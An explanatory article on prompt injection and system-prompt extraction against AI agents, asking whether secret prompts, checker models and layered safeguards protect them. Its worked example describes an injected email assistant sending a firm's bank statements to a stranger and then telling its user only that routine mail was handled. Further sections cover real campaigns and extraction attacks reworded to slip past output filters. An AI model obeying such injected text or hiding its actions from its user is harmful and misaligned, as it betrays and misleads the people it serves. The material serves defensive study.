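# Do Hidden Prompts and Multiple Models Protect AI Agents from Compromise?

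## How can text take over an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions such as sending email or running code. Agents sort mail, fix software and look things up on the web, and nearly all of that work involves reading text from people the user has never met. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An agent is *compromised* when such text makes it carry out the attacker's aim instead of its user's or developer's. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits the developer Simon Willison with coining it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

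Three common defences are to keep the agent's instructions secret, to have a second model check the first one's work, and to add further checks in the hope that an attack that gets past one will fail at another. Following an injection from start to finish helps show what each defence could achieve.

### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose Dana, the office manager of a small firm, uses an email assistant. The assistant's developer has written a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that goes into the model's input before anything from the user or the outside world. It describes the job, lists three tools (search the mailbox, open a message, send a message) and includes a rule to handle invoice queries without asking Dana and bring everything else to her.

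On Monday Dana asks the agent to go through the weekend's mail and deal with whatever is routine. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Instead it writes a *tool call*, a short structured line that names the search tool. An ordinary program around the model recognises the line, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer input and produces another tool call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer for Dana.

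One of the weekend's messages, from a stranger, looks like a supplier's query about an unpaid invoice, but it also contains a passage asking the assistant to send the firm's recent bank statements to an outside address. The program adds this message to the model's input like any other. If the injection works, the model's next tool call is to the send tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient and the statements as attachments. The call is valid, so the program executes it. In its summary, the assistant tells Dana that it dealt with four routine messages.

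Security engineers call this pattern a *confused deputy*, in which someone who lacks a privilege gets a party that has it to act on their behalf. Nobody stole a password, and no component broke down in the usual sense. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a case much like Dana's, where phishing emails lead email-monitoring agents to download malware.

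### One stream of text

The model has no separate places for Dana's request and the stranger's message. The program joins the system prompt, the request, the search results and the message end to end, and converts them into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at a security vendor and a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Fogel sees no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and the content an agent retrieves.

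Databases once had a similar problem, which *parameterised queries* solve completely. The programmer sends the command separately from the values entered in a web form, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and text that the developer regarded as data works as an instruction.

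Developers try to restore the missing boundary by putting markers around the different parts of the input and training models to rank those parts, with the system prompt above the user and the user above anything from outside. This ranking is usually called an *instruction hierarchy*. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe it as training a model to give more weight to text whose position or markers identify it as trusted. A model trained this way would usually treat the stranger's passage as something to mention to Dana and leave the bank statements where they are.

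But this training only gives the model a tendency to favour the system prompt, whereas a database engine is built so that it cannot execute the value. The model will favour the system prompt on inputs like its training examples and less dependably on others, and the attacker chooses the input. David C puts this kind of training in the same class as injection detectors and markers around data, because all of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one itself. He cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder, but he gives no figure for how much training a model to favour the system prompt helps. He concludes that nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and that developers should assume an attacker might do whatever the agent's tools allow.

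### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The stranger's message is an *indirect* injection, because it arrives in material the agent reads, and the user is the victim. In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to give a discount that its system prompt prohibits. Brodt and colleagues date the direct kind to 2022 and the indirect kind to 2023. They point out that the indirect kind can operate on a larger scale, because one poisoned web page can compromise every user whose agent retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

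In a *jailbreak*, a user persuades a model to break its own rules, for instance to give help it was trained to refuse. People often don't distinguish jailbreaking from injection; Google, for example, has described direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot. Brodt and colleagues separate the two by their roles in an attack. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input, while jailbreaking gets the model past a limit, set by training or the system prompt, that would otherwise block the action.

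An attacker often needs both, but not always. In the email assistant example, sending a bank statement is an ordinary office task that the model would do if Dana asked, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little here, since the request is harmful only because of who made it.

### Adding the three defences

If the developer keeps the system prompt secret, an attacker doesn't know that invoice queries go through without Dana's approval, or what the tools can do, and has to guess. Secrecy should therefore stop attackers from tailoring a message to this assistant. The six agencies treat leaked instructions as a risk because a leak could show malicious actors how a system is used and how it works.

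The developer could also add a *checker*, a model that judges another model's input, output or proposed action. Before the program executes a tool call, the checker receives the call along with Dana's request and decides whether the action fits. If Dana asked about an invoice and the call would send bank statements to an unknown address, the checker should reject it. This should prevent the harm even when the injection has already worked on the assistant. The agencies recommend something very similar, a secondary agent that validates new tasks against policy before execution. However, the checker may be vulnerable too, because it is also a language model and may have to process some of the attacker's text.

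The remaining option is to add more safeguards. One checker could screen incoming mail while another screens tool calls, and a *rule layer*, a fixed program that allows or blocks actions without consulting a language model, could block attachments to anyone outside the firm's address book. Several safeguards around one agent make a *stack*, and an attack must pass all of them to succeed. A stack should catch what any single safeguard lets through, provided the safeguards fail on different messages. The agencies advise using multiple overlapping layers, with several agents approving moderate-stakes actions and a human also approving high-stakes ones.

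### Counting failures

Researchers compare defences by the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Syed and colleagues cite an early example from Zhan and colleagues, who ran 1,054 test cases of indirect injection. Roughly one in four attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and more succeeded when the testers reinforced the injected instruction. These results are now out of date.

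A safeguard has two error rates. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it blocks. A developer can always lower one at the expense of the other, for example by blocking all mail to avoid any misses, so neither rate means much alone. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because nearly all mail is harmless. Suppose 10 messages in 10,000 carry an injection, and a checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 injections but also blocks about 100 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Google had a similar problem when it searched the web for injections. Most of what a naive search found was harmless, and much of it was research papers, blog posts and security articles about injections.

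All of these figures depend on who is attacking. An *adaptive attacker* studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. A test with a fixed list of old attacks measures how a defence does against attackers who don't adapt, so a defence can score very well on it and still fail against one who does.

The success rate per attempt understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying, even one who never adapts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, p is 0.01, and a hundred attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 95% after 300. If the success rate is cut tenfold, to one in a thousand, the attacker needs about a thousand attempts to reach 63%, and sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

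The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they aren't, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It is too high for a hundred copies of one message sent to the same assistant, because a model that ignored the first copy will probably ignore the rest, which makes them closer to a single attempt than to a hundred. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, which is one reason researchers run large public competitions in which people look for injections that work. David C also expects attackers to need several tries, and notes that the failed tool calls along the way are a warning if anyone is logging them.

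### Injection in real attacks

Indirect injection now occurs outside the laboratory, though most publicly documented attempts so far are crude. Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages, using pattern matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. Much of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, and text to keep agents off a site. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's machine, but these mostly looked like individuals experimenting. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and a scan of public web pages would miss an attack like the one on Dana, which arrives in a private inbox. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection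 is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it did find the same injection templates on multiple domains, which suggested organised tooling to its researchers.

Later attacks have involved money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns documented by the security vendor Zscaler. In one, a fake software documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. This result doesn't measure how often an attempt on any one model would succeed. The other campaign impersonated a cryptocurrency service, and two models rated the fake site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one.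 These were sandbox tests, so they show that such pages can deceive agents but not how many agents they have deceived in practice.

Injections have also come from less expected sources. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put injection text inside a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted code analysis, so the target was a model acting as a checker. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the large cloud provider's official command-line tool returned error messages with requests for AI agents to disclose details of the user's computer, the agents' own instructions, and the tools they were allowed to use. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that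 any agent complied, but an outsider was requesting the very information that a secret system prompt is meant to protect.

Security bodies do not regard prompt injection as a solved problem. OWASP's 2026 list of risks in language model applications ranks it first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement, and OWASP concedes that injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Its explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it yet, and we can't tell which from the public data. OWASP's advice holds in either case. It recommends designing the system on the assumption that an injection will eventually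 get through, and limiting what the model can then do. The six agencies go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out giving Dana's assistant access to the bank statements.

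## Why do security engineers avoid relying on secrecy?

Hiding an agent's instructions is an example of *security through obscurity*, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Security engineers distrusted this practice long before electronic computers existed, and their main arguments come from military ciphers.

### The enemy knows the system

*La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher. Engineers now call the second *Kerckhoffs's principle*: the system must not depend on secrecy, and the enemy should be able to get hold of it without causing trouble. By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant hiding the tables, codebooks and machines. He did not include the *key*, a short word or number that the correspondents agree on. His third requirement is that they can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

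His reason was that an army's cipher has many users. A few people exchanging letters for a short time can use almost any clever trick, but an army needs one method that will serve all its commanders for years. If each commander carries the codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if nobody is corrupt. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake two towns. An Austrian colonel had improved the *grille*, a metal plate with holes that show where to write each letter, and the resulting cipher seemed unbreakable. Kerckhoffs thought it was strong but still rejected it for war because it required secrecy.

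In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon made the principle a mathematical assumption. He defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, each with a probability of being chosen. The sender uses one of them to turn a message into a cryptogram, and the key specifies which one. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, and lacks only the key. This assumption is now known as *Shannon's maxim*, "the enemy knows the system".

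Codebreakers often don't know which type of cipher they are facing, but Shannon argued that they can treat the type as one more part of the key. Suppose there are three likely types with about the same number of keys each. Not knowing the type triples the number of possibilities, whereas adding one random letter to the key multiplies it by 26. If a method has no key, anyone who learns the method can read every message. Shannon accepted that an entirely new method is different, because the enemy can't put it on a list of candidates, but he thought its designer must still expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

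*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) brought the idea into computing as the principle of *open design*. Under this principle, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, and never on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise advises in its *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation or components secret.

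### Why a key is a better secret than a design

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish their methods. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that designers only have to treat the method as public while they are creating it. An army can keep its cipher machines locked up, as long as it would still be safe if the enemy captured one.

A good key is hard to guess, easy to replace, and not revealed by use. Having a huge number of possible keys doesn't guarantee the last property. For example, a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and a computer trying a billion a second would need roughly 13 billion years to go through them. But every message sent reveals some of the key, and Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of an English cryptogram are normally enough to leave only one solution. Kerckhoffs showed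 how to find such solutions by hand. About one letter in five in French is an E, so the most common symbol in a French cryptogram is probably an E, and the other letters can be worked out from there.

A design usually does worse than a key on all three properties. Designers borrow from each other, so an informed attacker can start with a short list of likely designs. Replacing a key means choosing another random number, but replacing a design means inventing and testing a new one, then sending it to everyone who uses the old one. A system's behaviour also reveals its design. Suppose an online shop holds back orders above a secret limit somewhere under £1,000. A customer who can see which orders are delayed can find the limit to the nearest pound in ten orders, by halving the remaining range each time. By contrast, a wrong guess at a random password rules out only that password. Codebooks,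 filtering rules and an AI agent's system prompt are all designs in this sense.

### How secret designs fail

Secret designs tend to leak, and the risk grows with the number of copies. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. Attackers don't always need a leak, because they can often work out a product's design by taking it apart. Anderson says in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005) that this takes surprisingly little effort for many hardware devices. Even organisations that specialise in secrecy have leaks. ISACA's *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* (2017) gives the example of the Shadow Brokers, a group that obtained attack tools from the US National Security Agency.

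The damage from a leak depends on what the owner has to replace. If a key leaks, the owner changes it, and only the messages sent under that key are exposed. If a design that relied on secrecy leaks, every copy is vulnerable until the owner replaces it. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that people who quote Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that keys be replaceable. Replaceable keys don't help much unless someone replaces them, and Kerckhoffs himself warned commanders not to count on changing keys in the middle of a long campaign.

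Secrecy also keeps out people who might find faults. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that ordinary use rarely reveals faults in protection, because ordinary users don't try to get in where they shouldn't. Someone has to look for the faults deliberately, and an open design lets any number of reviewers do so without leaking a secret. Kerckhoffs tells a story about a cipher that the French war ministry used for its attachés' reports from a war. An enciphered dispatch arrived one Sunday when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours.

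Anderson's more recent example is the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. These went about 20 years without a published attack because few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective.

However, publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. Anderson stresses that assurance comes from the scrutiny a component actually gets. Volunteers seldom read dull code such as drivers for smartcard readers, but an enemy government might pay people to read it. In that case, the attacker may be the only one who benefits from openness.

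### The case for some obscurity

Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that some people used to military security would keep a mechanism's design secret, even though they accepted that the mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance. They argued that secrecy would make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the risk of detection. An attacker who can't rehearse on a copy built from the design has to experiment on the real system, where each failed attempt may set off an alarm.

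Secrecy can also be valuable when it only delays an attacker, for example in wartime. According to a wiki article on *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the British attack on Enigma, the German cipher machine, went more slowly partly because the codebreakers didn't know the fixed wiring between its keyboard and its rotors. The wiring was not part of the key, and the Allies eventually broke Enigma.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house to explain why soldiers value secrecy so much more than cryptographers do. The first trespasser may well fall in, but the next one won't if he saw it happen or heard about it. The pit's value therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell each other.

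Computer systems often do badly on all of these. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. An attacker with one copy who picks a route at random has an 11 in 12 chance of freezing it. An attacker with many copies can try the routes in turn, will need six or seven copies on average, and can then post the answer online. Aitel (2004), in a mailing-list exchange with Swire, objected that one copy is enough because an attacker can run it repeatedly. Swire answered that this isn't possible when the program runs on somebody else's machine and the attacker has only occasional access to it. Both points seem right, and they suggest that obscurity is more useful when the owner controls every attempt and can limit them.

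Swire also describes hidden defences that last longer than the pit. The owner can fill in old pits and dig new ones at unpredictable times, which makes earlier trespassers' knowledge useless. A hidden camera can record a trespasser who never learns where it is. Each defence works because it has one property of a good key: the owner can change where the pits are, and using the camera doesn't reveal its location.

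In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. An army that published a map of its minefield would help the enemy without helping its own troops, because it can give them the map privately and order them to use it. The maker of a popular program can't order its users to install a repair and has no private way to reach them all, so announcing a flaw publicly may be the only way to inform the defenders.

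### Does secrecy slow defenders as much as attackers?

Anderson's paper calculates how secrecy affects the time an attacker needs to find a flaw. When testers have spent t hours finding and fixing bugs in a large system, standard reliability theory predicts a failure rate of about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. If K = 1 and t = 10,000, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours. Hiding the design makes each bug λ times harder to find, and Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With λ = 4, the search takes 40,000 hours if only the attacker lacks the design. But if the testers lacked it too, their 10,000 hours of work achieved only as much as 2,500 hours would have with the design. The two effects cancel, and the attacker again needs 10,000 hours.

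So the result depends on whether the owner can hide a design from attackers without hiding it from testers. Anderson thinks this is hard for mass-market software, because a few dozen employees with the source code do far less testing than tens of thousands of outside users without it. That argument is weaker for a small private system that only insiders test, where secrecy could make the attacker's search several times longer while the design stays secret.

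The calculation also assumes that people find bugs at random and fix them immediately. Anderson gives an extreme case that favors the attacker. A system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one of them, which takes about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular bug first. In such a system, outside review barely reduces the danger, and delaying attackers through obscurity may help more than opening the system to review. The PIN processors were the opposite case, since the first published attacks quickly led to many more.

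Announcements of software flaws provide some indirect evidence on the value of delay. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that became fully public at once with flaws that went through limited disclosure. Attacks spread faster after full disclosure and reached more of the firms. But they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same, according to an LSE article by the researchers. They infer that full disclosure also made defenders act faster. Keeping a known flaw quiet is different from keeping a design quiet, but in both cases a delay helps only if defenders use the time.

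### What if the secret comes out?

Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask whether the defence would still work after the secret came out. If a householder hides a safe behind a picture, a burglar who looks there still has to open the safe. The picture costs little and may stop a burglar who is in a hurry. If the householder hides cash behind the picture and has no safe, secrecy is the only protection.

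The objections about leaks and replacement are very serious for the cash but minor for the safe. The objection about review still matters for the safe, because nobody can warn the householder that the model is defective without knowing which model it is. One solution is to buy a model that many people have already tried to break, and hide only its location. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, similarly accepts that obscurity works in many cases and isn't bad in itself, but says that vendors and operators shouldn't depend on it as their primary protection.

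Secrecy meant as an extra layer of defense can become the main one without anyone deciding that it should. An owner who believes a flaw is well hidden has less reason to fix it. Anderson found that security vendors often kept quiet about bugs and shipped repairs only when something like television publicity forced them to. Schneier (2004) similarly argues in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that when governments hide their security measures, the public can't evaluate them and so can't press for better ones.

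Before relying on a secret for defence, an engineer should ask how many possibilities an attacker who knew everything else would have to try, and whether watching the system or making failed attempts would narrow them down. The engineer should also ask how many people and machines hold a copy, and how long it would take to replace every copy after a leak. A long random key in a sound cipher can do well on all of these tests. Kerckhoffs's codebook has enough copies to fail for that reason alone. A secret that fails any of the tests may still be worth keeping as an extra obstacle, but only if the owner would be willing to keep the system running once an attacker had published the secret.

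## Can a system prompt be kept secret?

### Why a model can disclose its instructions

A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, and it can use anything it reads in its answer. The prompt is usually plain text, and language models routinely repeat or summarise earlier text. A login system, by contrast, can check a password without being able to display it, because it stores only a scrambled version. *Prompt extraction* means recovering a hidden system prompt by interacting with the system.

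Many developers add an instruction not to reveal the prompt, but this instruction is only more text in the same sequence as the user's request, and the two compete for influence over the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared their influence in three small open models by measuring *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When extraction succeeded, the user's request already had far more weight than the developer's instruction at the first token of the answer. When extraction failed, the weights were more even.

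Yang and colleagues' explanation is that tokens in the user's request get slightly higher raw attention scores because the next word usually concerns what the user has just asked. The model converts scores to weights with an exponential function, which amplifies small differences, so a token that scores 1 higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. They then trained an addition to the input that pushed attention back towards the prohibition, and it reduced leakage about as much as the strongest existing defences. But they also trained it to produce refusals, so the result doesn't prove that attention was the cause.

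Even if a model never repeats its prompt, its behaviour can reveal what the prompt says. If Dana's email assistant answers invoice queries by itself and refers everything else to her, someone can work out the rule by sending it a few messages of each kind. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) reconstructed 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, using only answers to normal questions. According to a model used as a judge, about two thirds of the reconstructions would produce similar outputs to the originals, though the prompts' wording rarely matched.

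This approach misses any instruction that ordinary questions don't trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a history assistant that turns into a technology forecaster when the user types a certain keyword. Someone who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the instructions for the history assistant.

### Early leaks and experiments

The best-known early leaks came in 2023. Users extracted the prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which revealed its internal code name, Sydney, and its rules of behaviour. The prompt of Snapchat's My AI leaked the same year. In 2024 a public vulnerability record described an email assistant, similar to Dana's, that an attacker could manipulate into revealing its system prompt.

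Outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a leaked prompt was genuine, because models are good at inventing plausible ones. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) avoided this problem by giving 11 models prompts that the researchers already knew. An extraction counted as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order. Average success rates ranged from 68% to 95% across the models, with GPT-4 at 86%, and the attack cost less than $1 per prompt.

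They also trained a separate model to estimate whether a recovered text was genuine, based on how well several attempts agreed. On most of the models they tested, its confident judgements were right more than 90% of the time. But when they tried Claude 3, the recovered texts agreed with each other and still differed from the version Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Three sentences were missing and one was new. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in between, which is plausible, but agreement among the texts couldn't show whether it had.

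### Leaks from deployed applications

Yang and colleagues later tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including the GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They extracted prompts from 1,064 of them, and the rate on each platform was between 81% and 93.5%. They asked developers to confirm the leaks where they could reach them. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the content was consistent in at least 7 of 10 repeats and two researchers agreed that it was a leak.

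Every leaked prompt revealed how its application did its job, and 1.6% also contained access credentials that should never have been there, including a travel planner's key for a mapping service. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks on their platforms as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

Planted secrets allow a cleaner test, because no model can guess a random string. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three made-up credentials into a system prompt and set an adaptive attacker on it. With only their built-in safeguards, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each disclosed all three credentials. The attack peaked within 100 attempts on the first two models and at about 3,000 on Claude. Newer models have since replaced these three, but the result leaves little doubt that a credential in a prompt is at risk.

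### Did all 41 models leak?

In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave an automated attacker 20 attempts at each of 41 commercial models and counted at least one success on every model (*Just Ask*, 2026).

Zheng and colleagues didn't have the true prompts for most of these models, so they measured how closely the recovered texts agreed with each other. An *embedding model* turned each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in 3,072-dimensional space. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions, so the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which equals 1 when the directions are the same. They compared texts recovered by repeating one approach, then texts recovered by different approaches, and averaged the two results. They counted an average of at least 0.7 as success.

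They chose the 0.7 cutoff after looking at the scores, and the success rate depends heavily on it. With a cutoff of 0.75, 37 of the 41 models would count, compared with 30 at 0.80 and only 19 at 0.85.

A bigger problem is that recovered texts can match even when they don't come from a prompt. Models learn in training to describe themselves as helpful, honest and harmless, so two requests for a model's guidelines can get similar answers even if there is no hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues rated 68% of the recovered texts as weak, meaning they contained a basic identity and generic guidelines of this kind. Another 29% had detailed rules, and only one, from xAI's Grok, contained actual prompt text.

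Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. One model from the Chinese company StepFun usually named DeepSeek or OpenAI, depending on the approach. A developer is very unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own prompt, so these answers almost certainly came from training data, as Zheng and colleagues also conclude.

It isn't clear that all the models had a hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. A finished application comes with a system prompt, but a programmer who calls a model directly normally supplies one or does without. Anthropic, for example, states that the prompts it publishes for its Claude apps don't apply to its API. A provider may still add some text of its own. When the attacker tried Claude Opus 4.5, the model described its principles but denied that there was a document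 to quote.

The obvious control is to run the same procedure on a model with an empty prompt and see whether it also scores above 0.7. Zheng and colleagues didn't report one, though it would have been easy because 23 of their models have downloadable weights. Without this control, their result shows that all 41 models gave fairly consistent accounts of their rules, but not that their hidden prompts leaked.

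Their checks against known prompts are better evidence. The text recovered from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI published. For one of the agents inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the similarity was 0.94 to a prompt others had found by taking the software apart. Both texts listed the same prohibitions on changing files. Results were mixed for two open-source coding tools, with 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

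Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt during test conversations. But both tend to rise as a conversation goes on, which would produce a correlation anyway, and the test included no conversations without a prompt. They acknowledge in their limitations section that agreement is not the same as accuracy.

### Longer prompts and hidden output

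Agents' prompts may be harder to extract than chatbots' because they are often long, with descriptions of tools and procedures, and because users may see only what the agent does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested both effects on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They used 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. An existing extraction method recovered less as complexity rose, and it also did worse when a program removed everything except the final answer.

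The levels differ in more than length. The fourth adds defences, and the fifth consists of real commercial prompts, many of them from public collections of leaked prompts. So although long prompts were harder for this method to recover, people had evidently already obtained quite a few of them.

Li and colleagues also measured how many *structural keywords* an extraction recovered, meaning specifics such as tool names, domain terms and constraints. On chatbots, their own new method recovered 31% on average, compared with 20% for the best earlier method, and both varied enormously from prompt to prompt. They then tried six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers:

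| Agent | Keywords recovered, best earlier method | Keywords recovered, new method | Similarity of meaning, new method (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 0% | 77% | 82 |
| AppAgent | 7% | 33% | 83 |
| BrowserUse | 27% | 27% | 86 |
| SeeAct | 0% | 4% | 78 |
| Agent-S | 9% | 35% | 87 |
| UFO | 3% | 17% | 79 |

When five earlier methods were each tried on six agents, 24 of the 30 combinations recovered no keywords. The new method did much better, averaging 32%, about the same as on chatbots. The agents' complexity therefore did more to stop the old attacks than to protect the prompts in general. The agents could still type text where the attacker could read it, so we can't infer from this test what would happen if they couldn't. Dana's assistant also writes text that an attacker could read whenever it answers a stranger's email.

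The results also show that a similarity score can be high even when an attack recovers few or none of the keywords. On SeeAct, the new method scored 78 for similarity while recovering 4% of the keywords. On MobileAgent, the earlier methods recovered none and still scored between 54 and 74. Li and colleagues used a different embedding model from Zheng and colleagues, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but these results are a good reason to be cautious about a cutoff of 0.7.

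### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

Zheng and colleagues tested defensive instructions on four models with known prompts. Without any defence, the recovered text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. A one-sentence request not to share the configuration lowered this by 6.0%, to 0.676. An "attack-aware" instruction, which described the known kinds of extraction attempt and told the model to refuse them, lowered it by 18.4%, to 0.587. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple request slightly increased similarity, from 0.600 to 0.616.

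These percentages probably understate how much the instructions helped. The test prompts consisted largely of generic guidelines, so a model that described itself without revealing anything would still have scored well above zero. Nobody has measured this baseline, but if it were 0.5, for illustration, the attack-aware instruction would have cut the part of the score that reflects real leakage from 0.219 to 0.087, or by 60%. The simple request would have cut it by about 20%.

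Li and colleagues' test of a simple prohibition supports this reading. The prohibition lowered similarity for their method only from 81 to 73, but it cut the share of keywords recovered from 50% to 15%, so most of the specifics stopped leaking. However, none of the attacks in that test was designed to get past a defence.

Instructions seem to delay an adaptive attacker. In Deep and colleagues' main experiment, on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, the undefended prompt was fully exposed by round 9, with ten attempts per round. A severe leak took until round 49 when the prompt included an instruction never to reveal credentials, and until round 277 when it had security rules at both the start and the end. The exact order of the defences may be partly due to luck, but every defence that relied on the model to obey eventually failed.

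The survey of deployed applications supports the same conclusion. About 52% of the applications that leaked had an instruction not to reveal the prompt. That figure alone doesn't show that the instructions were useless, because they might have been more common among the 136 applications that didn't leak. But even if all 136 had one, roughly 80% of the applications with such an instruction would still have leaked.

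### Filters and stand-in prompts

An *output filter* is a fixed program that blocks an answer if it contains text from the prompt. In the 2023 experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested one that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped their original attack every time on all three models they tried, including GPT-4. They then changed the attack so that the answers no longer matched the prompt word for word. The filter still stopped nearly everything on the smallest model, but the new attack recovered 35% of prompts on a larger one and 72% on the largest. More capable models were better at following the attacker's instructions to disguise the text.

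Deep and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their output filter had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But both the filter and the program that counted leaks checked only for exact text from the prompt, so a paraphrased or encoded secret would have passed the filter and not been counted. They acknowledge this weakness, and their result covers only verbatim leaks. Blocking those is still useful for protecting a credential, because an attacker needs every character. Deep and colleagues also advise developers to keep credentials out of prompts altogether. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

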